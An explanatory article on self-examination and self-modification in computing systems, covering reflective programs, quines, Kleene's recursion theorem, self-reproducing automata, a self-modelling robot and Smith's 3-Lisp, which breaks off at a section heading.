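# How agents examine and modify their own structure

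## What does it mean for a system to examine its own structure?

A person, a computer program or a robot examines its own structure when it gets information about its parts and their arrangement from the parts themselves, so that a system built differently would reach a different finding. Computer scientists have built programs that can do this since the early 1980s. Philosophers and psychologists ask how far people can examine their own minds in a comparable way, and AI researchers have begun to test language models for the same ability. Three related abilities are carrying a description of oneself, thinking about whether one's own reasoning is sound, and changing one's own construction. Evidence for one of these abilities is easily mistaken for evidence of another, but a system can have one and lack another.

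### Agents, structure and state

An agent is anything that acts in an environment. *Agents and Environments*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp, a corporation and a program that buys and sells as examples. Writers on AI often use the word more narrowly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "AI agent" for systems that carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight. The broad sense suits this subject better because even a very simple agent can do most of the things we need to distinguish.

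The textbook divides an agent into a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound or keystrokes into percepts. The controller receives the percepts and issues commands, and the body's actuators turn the commands into actions. Since no controller has its whole past to hand, it works from a memory of what it has retained. If *s* is that memory, *p* the current percept and *c* the command, all at time *t*, two functions specify the controller:

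*s*ₜ₊₁ = remember(*s*ₜ, *p*ₜ)  and  *c*ₜ = command(*s*ₜ, *p*ₜ).

The agent's structure is what it consists of and how the parts fit together, including the two functions and the hardware that carries them out. Its state is the condition of that structure at a given moment while it runs, including the value of *s*. Its behaviour is the stream of commands and the actions that follow from them, which is ordinarily all an outside observer sees. In a person, the structure includes the wiring of the brain, and the state includes the pattern of activity passing through that wiring now.

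An agent's behaviour is not enough to determine its structure, because different structures can produce the same behaviour. One of the textbook's agents buys toilet paper for a household, and part of its rule is to stock up when the price falls below 90 percent of the average over the last 20 days. One controller could store the 20 prices and add them up each morning. Another could store a running average along with the prices and update it when a new price arrives. Both would place the same orders. Someone who saw only the orders could not tell which controller the agent used, and neither could the agent if it had only a record of its own purchases.

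### Programs, networks and policies

A program is a text, and source code is that text as programmers write it. An interpreter is another program that reads source code and carries out its instructions. In *Reflection and Open Implementations*, a survey of programs that work on programs, Tanter (2009) distinguishes the text from the "computational system", which is the program as it runs. Smith, in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, describes a running process as a collection of program and data structures with an inner processor that examines and manipulates them. The distinction matters because a text can sit on a disk for years without running, and only a running process has a state.

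Whether a program can examine itself depends on where the machine stores it. According to Tanter, the calculating engine that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1830s kept data in a separate store and the program in the internals of the machine, so the two could not be confused. Computers based on John von Neumann's design hold instructions in the same memory as data. A program on such a machine can read another program as data, and nothing in the design itself prevents it from reading or overwriting its own instructions.

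An artificial neural network is structured as layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that represents its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the unit's bias (another number), and applies a fixed function to the total. With incoming values of 1 and 0.4, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2, the total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3. The function's output, which the unit passes on, is its activation. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains that, given the weights and biases, one computes the activations layer by layer from input to output.

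Training adjusts a network's weights. They usually stay fixed after deployment, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), whereas activations, the values that arise during a computation, do not persist after it ends. So the weights are structure and the activations are state. Together with the layout of the layers, the weights describe the network as fully as source code describes a program, but no single weight need correspond to a rule a programmer would recognise.

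Theorists use two further notions, policy and utility function, to discuss agents without settling what is inside them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define a policy as a function that selects the next action from the history of actions and percepts so far. A utility function scores histories. Theirs gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up, weighting step *t* by γᵗ⁻¹, for some γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a full score adds 1 to the total at the first step but only 0.81 at the third. A lower γ reduces the weight of later steps further, which makes the agent less patient. A policy describes what an agent does in every possible situation and a utility function describes what it is after, but neither has to exist as a component that an engineer could point to. The two toilet-paper controllers,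 for example, have the same policy, but neither contains a table of it.

### A delivery robot and five things it might do

A robot that carries packages, mail or coffee around an office is a stock example in the field, and *Prototypical Applications*, another section of the same textbook, describes one. Suppose a simple model runs on this program:

```
threshold = 0.20
repeat:
    if battery_charge() < threshold:
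        drive_to(dock)
    else:
        route = plan(next_address)
        follow(route)
```

The planner compares possible routes and logs the routes it compared, the estimated time for each, and the one it picked. The battery rule is realistic, since Nav2, a navigation package for real robots, includes a low-battery test, and the example in its documentation sets the minimum at 0.5. Suppose also that a technician connected to the robot while it was running and raised the battery threshold to 0.30 without changing the program text.

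The threshold is part of the robot's structure because it stays in place from one delivery to the next and determines how the robot responds to every reading of its charge, as code does elsewhere in the machine. It is a borderline case because it is also the value of a variable, which a technician can change in a second. The charge itself, which drops as the robot moves, is state.

When asked how it works, the robot might play a stored sentence from its manual through a loudspeaker: "The robot returns to its dock when the charge falls below 20 percent." The sentence describes the robot's model line, and its information came from the engineers who wrote it before this particular robot left the factory. The technician's visit has made the sentence false, but the robot would have played it in the same way if it were still true. Similarly, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*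 (2026) points out that a language model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the usual design for such systems) merely because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

Printing its source code brings the robot closer to examining its own workings. The printout is about the program text and is copied from the file that holds it, so a different planner would produce a different printout. The robot can copy the characters without understanding what the lines mean. The printout shows the program as written, not as it is running. Its first line still contains 0.20, so even though the copy is accurate, a reader who used it to predict when this robot will next head for the dock would get the wrong answer.

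The robot can get the right answer by reading the threshold's current value from the place in memory that the battery rule uses, which gives 0.30. Robot software routinely supports this. ROS 2's *Parameters*, part of the documentation for a robot software framework, describes settings that a program can read and change while it runs, without any change to its code. In a beginner's exercise in ROS 2's *Understanding ROS2 Parameters*, the user reads one colour value of a small demonstration program, which is 86, then sets another to 150 and watches the window change colour. Such a reading is dependable but very narrow, since the robot could not work out from 0.30 alone what the number is for.

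The robot might also judge that its last plan was hasty. It finds in its log that the planner compared two routes before a trip across the whole building, and it applies a standard that calls for at least five on a trip of that length. This is reflection on reasoning, and it requires both the log and the standard, since the log alone can't establish that the plan was hasty. The judgment can be correct without explaining why the planner stopped at two routes. The log would be the same whether the planner hit a time limit, its code never looks at more than two routes, or the processor was busy with the camera.

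Overwriting the threshold produces no finding. The robot replaces 0.30 with 0.40, and from then on it heads for the dock at 35 percent charge, where it used to carry on. This changes its policy but not what counts as a successful delivery. The robot might derive the new number from its own records, which show two breakdowns in a corridor last week, or it could get the number from head office or a random number generator. It doesn't have to read the old value first, because a command to write 0.40 works whatever was there before.

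### Four questions

The five acts differ along several lines at once, and four questions pull those lines apart.

**What does the system examine?** The robot's printout shows a text, its reading gives a setting currently in force, and its judgment that a plan was hasty is about the plan's merit. In conversation, any of these might be called the robot "looking at itself". A claim that a system examines itself is incomplete without the object examined, which may be code, weights, a momentary value, a past episode, or the quality of a line of thought.

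**How does the system get the information?** The robot could learn its threshold without reading it. If its trip records show that it has turned for the dock at 29 percent several times and never at 31, it can infer that the threshold is about 30 percent. That conclusion is correct and concerns the robot's own structure, but anyone with the same records could have drawn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists several ways people can learn about their own minds that work equally well for other people's: psychology books, a facial expression in the mirror, readouts of brain activity, and patterns of past behaviour. Most philosophers would not say that a woman who discovers her anger in a mirror has introspected. They reserve the word for a way of learning about her mind that only she can use, although they disagree about what else it must be like.

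**Would the finding differ if the structure differed?** This question distinguishes reading the threshold from reciting the manual. If the threshold changes to 0.35, the reading becomes 0.35, while the loudspeaker still plays "20 percent". The recitation does depend on the robot's structure in one way, since the sentence is stored in the robot's memory and a different stored sentence would have produced a different recitation. The question therefore has to concern the thing described, so a report about the threshold must vary with the threshold and not just with the stored sentence. The question about routes is still needed, because the inference from trip records also passes this test. A different threshold would have left different records, but the information went out through the robot's behaviour and came back in through those records.

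**Can the system use the finding to change the structure?** A robot does this if it reads a setting of 0.30, connects it with the two breakdowns and changes it to 0.40. Computer scientists say that a system and its description of itself are causally connected when each affects the other. Much self-examination lacks this connection. Writing on the printout, for example, does not change the robot. Even where settings can be changed, a program can limit the changes. A ROS 2 program can register a routine that checks each proposed change to its settings and rejects the ones it should not accept.

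### Examining without changing, and changing without examining

Tanter compares examining and modifying structure to read and write permissions in a file system, where a user may have either or both. Everyday programming tools show the difference. A class browser, which displays a program's components, only needs to read the program's structure. A debugger reads both the structure and the running process, and some debuggers can also change the process as it runs. These tools are usually used on other programs, but a system can also read its own structure without being able to change it. For example, the delivery robot could have a small monitor that reads the threshold once a minute and sends it to a screen in the basement, but has no permission to write. The robot would then be examining part of its own structure without modifying it.

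A system can also change its own structure without examining it, which takes even less machinery. Among possible kinds of self-modification, Everitt and colleagues list a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer system. The rover's own action changes its future policy, but the rover has no description of its computer and does not check its settings or evaluate its plans. If self-modification means a change in an agent's structure through the agent's own action, the collision qualifies, because that definition requires neither knowledge nor intention. One may still feel that an accident should not count, and the paper itself puts the term in quotation marks at this point.

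The same list includes a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code. The robot might have studied itself and made a deliberate repair, which would be the opposite of the collision. It might equally have installed a file from the manufacturer without reading it, in which case it examined no more of itself than the rover did.

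## How can a system get a full description of itself?

If the delivery robot carried a description of all its parts, the description would be one of those parts. To be complete, it would have to include a description of itself, which would also have to be described, and so on without end. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter from a NASA study of automation in space, lists this regress among the common arguments that no machine can copy itself. It also lists the argument that a machine with no stored description could never finish inspecting its own parts, because the part doing the inspecting cannot inspect itself.

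Both arguments fail. The regress arises only if a system has to store its entire description, but it could store part of it and work out the rest. The problem with the inspecting part arises only if one fixed part does all the inspecting.

### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Programmers regard it as cheating if the program opens its own file and prints the contents. This quine is in Python, a common programming language:

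```
t = 'me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(me)'
me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(me)
```

The first line stores a 46-character text under the name `t`. The text looks like two instructions, but Python does not run them because they are inside quotation marks.

The second line holds the same two instructions without the quotation marks, so this time Python runs them. The first instruction joins four pieces into a longer text called `me`: the characters `t = `, the stored text in quotation marks (produced by `repr(t)`), a line break (`chr(10)`), and the stored text again without quotation marks. The first two pieces make up line 1 of the program, and the last is line 2. The second instruction prints `me`, which matches the program character for character.

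The program avoids a regress by storing a description of only its second line. The first line is that description with quotation marks around it and `t = ` in front, which the program can add itself. The same text therefore serves as instructions in line 2 and as the data those instructions work on in `t`. Longer quines follow the same plan. The one in Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, which Minea (2019) reproduces in the university lecture *The Recursion Theorem*, opens with a long table of characters that represents the rest of the program.

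*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) says that referring to part of oneself is generally harmless, while referring to the whole can lead to paradox but need not. The paper suggests that these apparent paradoxes are resolved once time is taken into account. In the quine, for example, the description of both lines exists only after Python has built `me`. The paper also reports that the biologist Robert Rosen, who thought self-modelling was fundamental to life, kept running into paradoxes and regresses and concluded that no Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) could model a living thing. Even if he was right, a complete self-description can't be the obstacle, because two lines of Python can produce one.

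### Kleene's recursion theorem

The quine only prints its own text, but the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do anything with its own text that a program can do with any text. He gave the result little prominence at first. Moschovakis (2010) notes in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* that the proof took up the last two lines of one section of a short 1938 paper.

Let *f* be a total computable function on programs, meaning a procedure that takes any program text and always returns a program text. It may shorten programs, scramble them or replace them with unrelated ones. One version of the theorem is that for every such *f* there is a program *e* that computes the same function as the program *f*(*e*), so at least one program behaves the same after *f* is applied to it.

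In the proof, run(*x*, *y*) is the output of program *x* on input *y*. If *x* never stops on *y*, there is no output. Programs, inputs and outputs are all texts, so a program can take another program, or itself, as input.

1. For any program *x*, let *d*(*x*) be a program with these instructions: "On input *y*, first run *x* on the text of *x*. If this produces a text *z*, run *z* as a program on *y*." In symbols, run(*d*(*x*), *y*) = run(run(*x*, *x*), *y*). To write down *d*(*x*) one only has to paste *x* into a template. One doesn't have to run *x*, so *d* delivers a program for every *x*, including an *x* that never stops.
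2. Since *f* and *d* are both total and computable, so is the function that takes *x* to *f*(*d*(*x*)). Some program *v* computes it, so run(*v*, *x*) = *f*(*d*(*x*)) for every *x*.
3. Let *e* be *d*(*v*).
4. Then run(*e*, *y*) = run(*d*(*v*), *y*) = run(run(*v*, *v*), *y*) = run(*f*(*d*(*v*)), *y*) = run(*f*(*e*), *y*). The second equality comes from step 1, the third from step 2 and the others from step 3. So *e* and *f*(*e*) give the same output on every input.

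The key step is to run *v* on its own text. The quine does the same when its second line works on a stored copy of itself.

Suppose we want a program that counts the characters of its own text. Let *f* turn any text *x* into the one-line program `print(n)`, with the number of characters in *x* in place of `n`. Every text has a length, so *f* is total. By the theorem some program *e* does the same as *f*(*e*), and *f*(*e*) prints the length of *e*. The proof supplies such a program, but a neater one comes from changing `print(me)` to `print(len(me))` in both lines of the quine:

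```
t = 'me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(len(me))'
me = "t = " + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(len(me))
```

The program prints 109, which is correct because the first line has 57 characters, the line break counts as one, and the second line has 51. Here *f*(*e*) is `print(109)`, which has ten characters. The two programs have quite different texts but produce the same output, which is all the theorem guarantees.

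Another version of the theorem is closer to the way a programmer would use it. The online textbook section *The Recursion Theorem* states that for every program *p* there is a program *q* that, on any input *r*, does what *p* would do with the text of *q* as its first input and *r* as its second. This follows from the first version if we let *f*(*x*) be the program *p* with *x* filled in as its first input. A programmer can therefore write *p* as though the text of the finished program *q* were already available, because the theorem guarantees that *q* exists. *q* might search its own text for a word, or even simulate itself on other inputs, although that will not let it predict everything it would do.

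### What a program gains from having its own text

Giving programs access to their own text does not enlarge the set of functions they can compute. For example, the 109-character program and `print(109)` have the same output. In general, a program without access to its own text can compute whatever *q* computes using *q*'s text, if a programmer includes that text in the program as fixed data.

Self-reference does add a way of putting programs together, according to work by the computer scientist John Case and his students. *Machine Self-Reference*, Case's overview of this work, treats self-reference as a control structure, a means of building a new program out of given ones. If-then-else, the most familiar control structure, takes a test and two programs and builds a program that runs one or the other depending on the test. Self-reference takes a program *p* and builds the program *q* of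 Kleene's theorem. Case reports a result from Jim Royer's doctoral dissertation that neither if-then-else nor self-reference can be built from the other alone, but that every control structure can be built from the two together.

So a programming system that has decisions but no self-reference would lack some ways of combining programs. The result does not show that a program with access to its own text will play better chess or find its own bugs. Case calls the early work, including Royer's, "preliminary attempts" to understand mathematically what self-knowledge is useful for. He also describes this self-knowledge as low-level. The program has every character of its text, but what it does with them depends on what the programmer built in.

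### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

John von Neumann, whose computer design stores instructions as data, asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted machines that could do useful work besides reproducing and could grow more complex through evolution, and he took inspiration from Alan Turing's universal computing machine.

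Von Neumann worked out his design for a self-reproducing machine in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which was unfinished when he died. The design uses an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Nearly all the cells start out inert. A machine is a patch of cells in suitable states, and building one means putting the cells of an inert patch into the right states.

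The design centres on a constructor, which reads a row of cells beside it. The row lists the position and side lengths of a rectangle, followed by the state that each cell in it should have, and the constructor builds that rectangle. It can build any machine this way, but a machine seems unable to contain its own description. For a rectangle of *n* cells, the row holds *n* + 6 numbers, *n* + 5 commas and a full stop, so it takes up at least 2*n* + 12 cells. A machine of 100 cells would need a description of at least 212 cells, which wouldn't fit inside it.

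Von Neumann avoided the difficulty by adding two parts, a copier that can duplicate a row of any length and a control that sets the order of work. The control has the constructor build the machine that the row describes, then has the copier duplicate the row and attach the duplicate to the new machine. If a machine made of a constructor, copier and control is given a row that describes those three parts, the constructor builds a second set, the copier gives that set its own row, and the result is identical to the original. The row doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Like the text `t` in the quine, the description is used in two ways, here as instructions for building and as data to copy. If the designer adds a description of a fourth machine to the row, the automaton builds that machine along with its own duplicate, which is how it could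 do useful work.

Living cells divide the labour in a similar way, as *Theoretical Background* explains. The cell's machinery reads its DNA to make proteins, and it also copies the DNA for the next generation. The same chapter mentions viruses, which exploit this machinery because it follows whatever instructions it receives, so a cell that takes in a virus's genes builds viruses. Von Neumann's constructor would likewise build a different machine if someone attached a different row. The row describes the automaton because its designer wrote the right one, and no part of the automaton checks that the description matches.

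Von Neumann gave two reasons for having the copier work from the row instead of duplicating the machine directly. First, the copier has to stimulate a cell and observe its reaction to find out what state it is in. In a working machine, the stimulus could set off neighbouring cells and change the machine while the copier was still reading it. The cells in the row stay quiet when stimulated. Second, and more tentatively, he thought that trying to copy a machine without a description would very likely lead to logical contradictions like those that arise when a definition refers to a list to which it belongs. He left no argument for this, and his editor, Arthur Burks, could only guess at what he had in mind.

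Later theorists showed that a machine could start with less than von Neumann gave his. *Theoretical Background* summarises a design by Thatcher in which built-in circuits write out a description of everything in the machine except themselves. These circuits are so simple that the machine can infer their construction from what they write. The quine recovers its first line in much the same way.

### Machines that inspect their own bodies

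In the 1970s Richard Laing designed machines that start with no description of themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) details one of his designs. The original machine is a string of parts that includes a special-purpose constructor, a general-purpose constructor and a destroyer. The special-purpose constructor first builds a second, temporary machine with an analyser that identifies the original's parts. The temporary machine uses these findings to make a device that writes out a complete description of the original. The temporary machine then removes the device, and the original's destroyer removes the temporary machine. Finally, the general-purpose constructor builds a duplicate from the description, and the destroyer removes the description.

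The description is complete even though the analyser does not inspect itself, because the analyser is not part of the original machine. The original contains the constructor that builds analysers. The analyser identifies this constructor along with everything else, so the duplicate can build its own analyser when it needs one.

A system can bring its inspecting part into view in other ways. *Theoretical Background* suggests using several perceiving organs that share the task. Case imagines a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies the program it sees there onto a board. The robot can see its whole mechanism in the mirror, and because the board is outside the robot, the copy does not add another part that the robot must copy.

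Laing avoided von Neumann's difficulty about disturbance by assuming a world in which an analyser can recognise every type of component without taking the machine apart. In von Neumann's grid, a machine cannot read the state of an arbitrary cell it comes across. The difficulty returns whenever inspecting a machine changes it. Freitas and Merkle note that an analyser that has to penetrate a machine may alter it and then have to undo the change. Still, Laing's design counts against von Neumann's suspicion that copying without a prior description leads to contradiction.

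It is harder to say whether a real machine could inspect itself completely. Freitas and Merkle quote an objection from a critic named Friedman, who grants that self-inspection could work inside a computer, or with prefabricated parts that carry serial numbers. But he cannot see how sensors would reach the interior of a machine built from molecules, which is most of the machine. Freitas and Merkle describe a much more modest physical demonstration. Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a transistor circuit out of LEGO-based modules, with no stored instructions for its assembly. The circuit received observations of its own layout and turned them into commands for a robot, which assembled a second circuit. The robot did not copy itself, and the circuit was small and had its parts in plain view.

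A complete list of parts may also leave out what the parts do. Hickinbotham and Stepney make this complaint in *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation* about artificial-life programs that reproduce by reading and copying their own code. They call these programs "sophisticated Quines" because they make no use of an abstract model of what they are. The label fits the quine above only loosely, since that one does not read its own code. But neither program could use its copy to predict the effect of altering a line.

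### A robot that infers its body from its movements

A robot can also infer how it is built from what happens when it moves, and here the result is a model it can use for prediction. *Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes an early robot of this kind. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. It had no camera and no plan of its own body. The researchers told it only that its body was some flat arrangement of eight limbs, which left open many possible chains and branching shapes.

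The robot started with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then produced 15 candidate models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way. Next, the program looked for a movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most, since a movement with the same predicted tilt in every model would have provided little new information. The robot carried out the chosen movement, and the program revised the candidates to fit the new reading. After 16 such cycles, the program kept the most accurate model.

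To test whether the robot's choice of movements mattered, the researchers compared this procedure with two others that used random movements. They ran 30 trials of each procedure on the intact robot and 30 after part of one leg had come off, with 16 movements per trial.

| Procedure | Correct layout, intact robot | Mean model error, intact robot | Mean error in length of damaged leg |
|---|---|---|---|
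| 16 random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.62 cm | 5.60 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.70 cm | 4.55 cm |
| Movements chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.31 cm | 2.17 cm |

Choosing the movements clearly helped, but 17 of the 30 trials still ended with a wrong layout. The robot could not directly check whether a model was right, but it could measure how much its candidate models agreed with one another. Across the 30 trials, disagreement correlated moderately with error (rank correlation 0.425), so the researchers took the model from the trial with the most agreement and had the program use it to design 30 ways of walking. On the real robot, these showed a clear trend of forward movement, though not always as far as predicted, while 30 random behaviours showed no such trend. According to the paper, robots that recover from damage by physical trial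 and error alone need hundreds or thousands of trials, whereas this one moved 16 times and ran about 250,000 simulations.

The result for the damaged leg is limited because, after the damage, the program kept the layout it had inferred and adjusted only the sizes of the limbs. It could detect that a leg had become shorter, and by roughly how much, but not that someone had added a ninth limb. As with the delivery robot's trip records, an outsider could have used the movements and tilt readings just as well.

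### Completeness, and what happens when the system changes

The quine, von Neumann's row and Laing's analyser each give a complete description, but only at a certain level. The quine's 99 characters are its entire text, but they don't describe what `print` does, which depends on the Python interpreter. Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, argues that no computable model can achieve complete self-reference. A program may rewrite its own text, he says, and in a suitable language it might rewrite its interpreter too, but it still runs on a processor that works the way its makers built it. This is compatible with Kleene's theorem, which takes the interpreter as given and concerns only the text, but it means that any claim to a "full" description has to specify the level. The walking robot's model recorded only how the limbs fitted together and how long they were. It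 was not full at any level, since it left out the motors, the wiring and the modelling program.

The routes differ more when someone alters the system. Suppose a programmer adds the comment `# checked on Friday` to the end of the quine's second line. Python ignores comments, so the program still prints its old text, without the comment, and is no longer a quine. The original printed its text correctly because its author had made the two lines match. It never read its own file or inspected the running machine.

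Von Neumann's automaton has the same weakness. If a cell of the constructor changes after the designer has written the row, and the constructor still works, its offspring will lack the change. Laing's machine makes a new description each time it reproduces, so its offspring inherit every alteration, including faults. Freitas and Merkle cite Peter Silcox's warning that a chance fault might disable the part meant to keep such machines from evolving, and that all the descendants would then lack it. The walking robot's model was out of date from the moment the leg broke until the robot had moved and modelled itself again. The robot could not have detected a change that had no effect on tilt.

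*Theoretical Background* proposes that a machine could keep a stored description, inspect itself, and compare the two. Any mismatch would point to a change since the designer wrote the stored description, and in some cases the machine could repair itself. But a mismatch alone does not show which description to trust. The delivery robot would find 0.20 in its program text and 0.30 in its memory, and if it reset the value in memory to 0.20, it would undo the technician's deliberate change.

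## When does a self-description count as self-examination?

A quine, a program that prints its own source code, produces a complete and correct description of itself without examining anything. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that to reason usefully about itself, a system needs an internal account of itself, a two-way causal connection between that account and the system, and a vantage point from which to use the account. He designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, whose running programs have all three.

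### The canoeist and the debugger

Smith asks his readers to imagine capsizing a canoe in difficult rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs an account of what she was doing when the canoe capsized. A name for herself or a general description such as "a careful paddler" would not help. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, tells a fuller version in which he realises that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. He could not have learned this if he had forgotten what he was doing before the spill, and the lesson is worthless if he paddles the same way next time. He also needs to reflect soon after reaching the shore, because a canoeist in the water is too busy to think about technique and may have forgotten the details by the following month.

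Smith's example of an account with no connection is a drunk who lectures about the evils of drink without noticing that the story applies to him. Everything he says may be true of him, but it affects him no more than the sentence from the manual affects the delivery robot.

Smith's computing example is a debugger that reads stack frames. A stack frame is a block of memory that the machine sets up when one procedure calls another. It holds the called procedure's variables and the place to return to. Smith regards these frames as descriptions of the running process, in a rather inelegant language. They are always available and always true, because the process could not run without them. To affect the program, a debugger also needs a way to write new values back. The vantage point is harder to arrange, because a debugger that runs inside the process it examines has its own frames on the same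 stack. Its programmers have to make it avoid those frames so that its variables don't clash with the program's.

Two lines of Python run into the same trouble:

```
for name in globals():
    print(name)
```

`globals()` returns the table of names a program is using, and the loop is supposed to list them. But the loop uses a variable of its own, `name`, which Python adds to the table on the first pass. Run as a complete program, the loop prints one entry and then stops with the error "dictionary changed size during iteration". The table is accurate and up to date, but the loop fails because it adds to the table while reading it.

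### A model that the machine ignores

Any general-purpose computer can run a model of any other, including itself, but Smith points out that having such a model does not change how the underlying machine works. One of his examples is a program for repairing electronic circuits. Its users want to give it the rule "unless you have been told that the power supply is broken, assume that it works". An ordinary theorem prover cannot follow this rule, because it draws only the conclusions that follow from its premises. Its users could instead describe to it how a prover that makes such assumptions would behave. It could then reason correctly about that other prover, but it would still assume nothing about the power supply.

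In a causally connected system, when the system decides to assume something, it does assume it. Smith compares the two-way link between a system and its self-description to a magic kingdom where every cake produces its recipe and every recipe produces its cake. He argues in the 1982 work that the link has to reach the basic workings of the machine, so the designer must build it into the language from the start because a programmer cannot add it later.

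The delivery robot has several descriptions of its battery threshold, and they differ in which half of the link they have.

| Description of the threshold | Does changing the running robot change the description? | Does changing the description change the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the manual | No | No |
| Program text on disk | No | Yes, at the next restart |
| Figure on the basement screen | Yes, within a minute | No |
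| Value in memory | Yes | Yes |

Only the value in memory meets Smith's requirement, although the monitor that feeds the basement screen also examines the robot. The return path adds the power to act on a finding, which Smith required because he wanted a system's reasoning about itself to affect its behavior. His criterion is therefore sufficient for self-examination but stricter than necessary.

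### How a 3-Lisp program gets hold of its own state

Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data. The expression `(+ 2 3)` is an instruction to add, and it is also a structure that another piece of Lisp can take apart. Ordinarily the processor that works through these structures is out of the program's reach. At each step it has to keep track of

- the expression it is working on,
- the environment, which records what each name stands for at that point, and
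- the continuation, which is whatever remains to be done with the result.

For example, when the processor reaches `(* 2 5)` in `(+ x (* 2 5))`, the current expression is `(* 2 5)`. The environment records that `x` is 3, and the continuation is "add the result to 3, then carry on with the rest of the program".

Lisp programmers had long been able to write the Lisp processor as a Lisp program, known as a metacircular interpreter. Running a whole program through one gives the same results as running it directly, only more slowly. But the interpreter is just a model of the processor, so if the program inside it reaches an instruction to quit, that program ends and the interpreter keeps running.

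Smith turned the model into a working part of the machine by changing how it deals with one kind of procedure. When the 3-Lisp processor meets an ordinary procedure, it works out the arguments and then works through the procedure's instructions. When it meets a reflective procedure, it calls the procedure directly, as though the procedure were a piece of the processor's own code. It passes along the arguments from the current expression exactly as the programmer wrote them, together with the environment and the continuation. Here is the simplest of his examples:

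```
(define three
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))
```

The empty brackets show that `three` takes no arguments, while `env` and `cont` receive the environment and the continuation. The last line passes the numeral 3 to the continuation. In `(+ 11 (three))` the continuation is "add the result to 11", so the answer is 14. A plain 3 would have the same effect. Smith's procedure `quit` receives the same environment and continuation but uses neither. It returns the word QUIT!, so in `(+ 11 (quit))` the addition never happens. Another of his procedures, `bound`, checks the environment to see whether a name stands for anything and passes the answer to the continuation, so it reads the state of the run without changing its course.

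A more useful example calculates 2 + 3 × (4 ÷ (*x* − 1)), which fails when *x* is 1 because it divides by zero. Before the multiplication begins, a reflective procedure saves the continuation, which at that point is "add the result to 2". If the program then finds that *x* is 1, it calls a second reflective procedure with the number 15. This procedure discards the continuation it receives, "divide 4 by the result, multiply by 3, and add that to 2", and passes 15 to the saved one instead, so the answer is 17. A 3-Lisp user can write an escape like this in a few lines, whereas other dialects of Lisp have one only if the language's designers supply it.

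When a reflective procedure returns control, the program must resume with the environment and continuation as the procedure left them, even if they differ from those before the call. *Procedural Reflection*, a section of the 3-Lisp manual, treats this as the causal connection that true reflection requires, and as the trickier part to implement.

The reflective procedure gets its vantage point by running in its own environment, with its own continuation. Its names therefore do not end up in the table it is inspecting, whereas the Python loop's names did. It can inspect the program only as it was at the moment of the call, so it cannot observe itself running. Smith doubts that any computational process could examine itself while it is reflecting, since it has to step back from itself to do so.

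Valitutti and Trautteur (2017) try to narrow this gap in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*. Their modified Lisp interpreter executes every instruction twice, once in the ordinary run and once in a second run that also inspects the program's code. The inspection stays in step with the program, but the two are still separate processes. They leave to later work the question of how far the second run should alter the first, so the prototype has only half of Smith's causal connection.

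### An infinite tower on a finite machine

A reflective procedure is a 3-Lisp program, so it needs a processor to run it. Because the procedure may itself call reflective procedures, that processor must also be able to hand over its expression, environment and continuation. It must therefore be another copy of the 3-Lisp processor program, which needs its own processor, and so on up. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, numbers the levels of the resulting tower of processors. The user's program is at level 0, the processor that runs it is at level 1, and the processor that runs level 1 is at level 2. Every level from 1 upwards has the same code but its own state.

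No machine can run infinitely many processors, but almost all of them would be doing the same thing. Des Rivières calls a level "boring" if it processes only the processor program's standard code. With an ordinary program, level 1 processes what the user wrote, and every level from 2 up is boring. If the user's program calls a reflective procedure, some of the user's code runs at level 1. Level 2 then processes that code, and the boring levels start at 3. As long as the user's code reaches only a finite number of levels, a machine can leave out the boring levels above without affecting the results.

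He starts from a conventional machine that can run ordinary programs but not reflective procedures. The machine runs the user's program directly until it meets a reflective procedure. It then starts again, running a copy of the processor program, which runs the user's program. If the reflective procedure calls a reflective procedure, the machine inserts another copy. The method works, but each extra layer typically slows a program by orders of magnitude.

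A faster method avoids the restart. The machine uses its present state to construct the environment and continuation that level 1 would have held if it had been running all along, and carries on from there. Once only boring work remains at the upper level, it drops back down. In general it is very hard to tell whether dropping down is safe, because the user's code may have made a change at the upper level that takes effect only later, which des Rivières calls a time bomb. 3-Lisp suits the method because its processor does not accumulate records as one procedure calls another. Smith reports that the program that implements the whole tower takes about 50 lines.

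The tower is one way to let a program inspect itself, but other designs don't use it. Mitchell Wand and Daniel Friedman, for example, modelled a useful kind of reflection without a tower.

### Maes's definition

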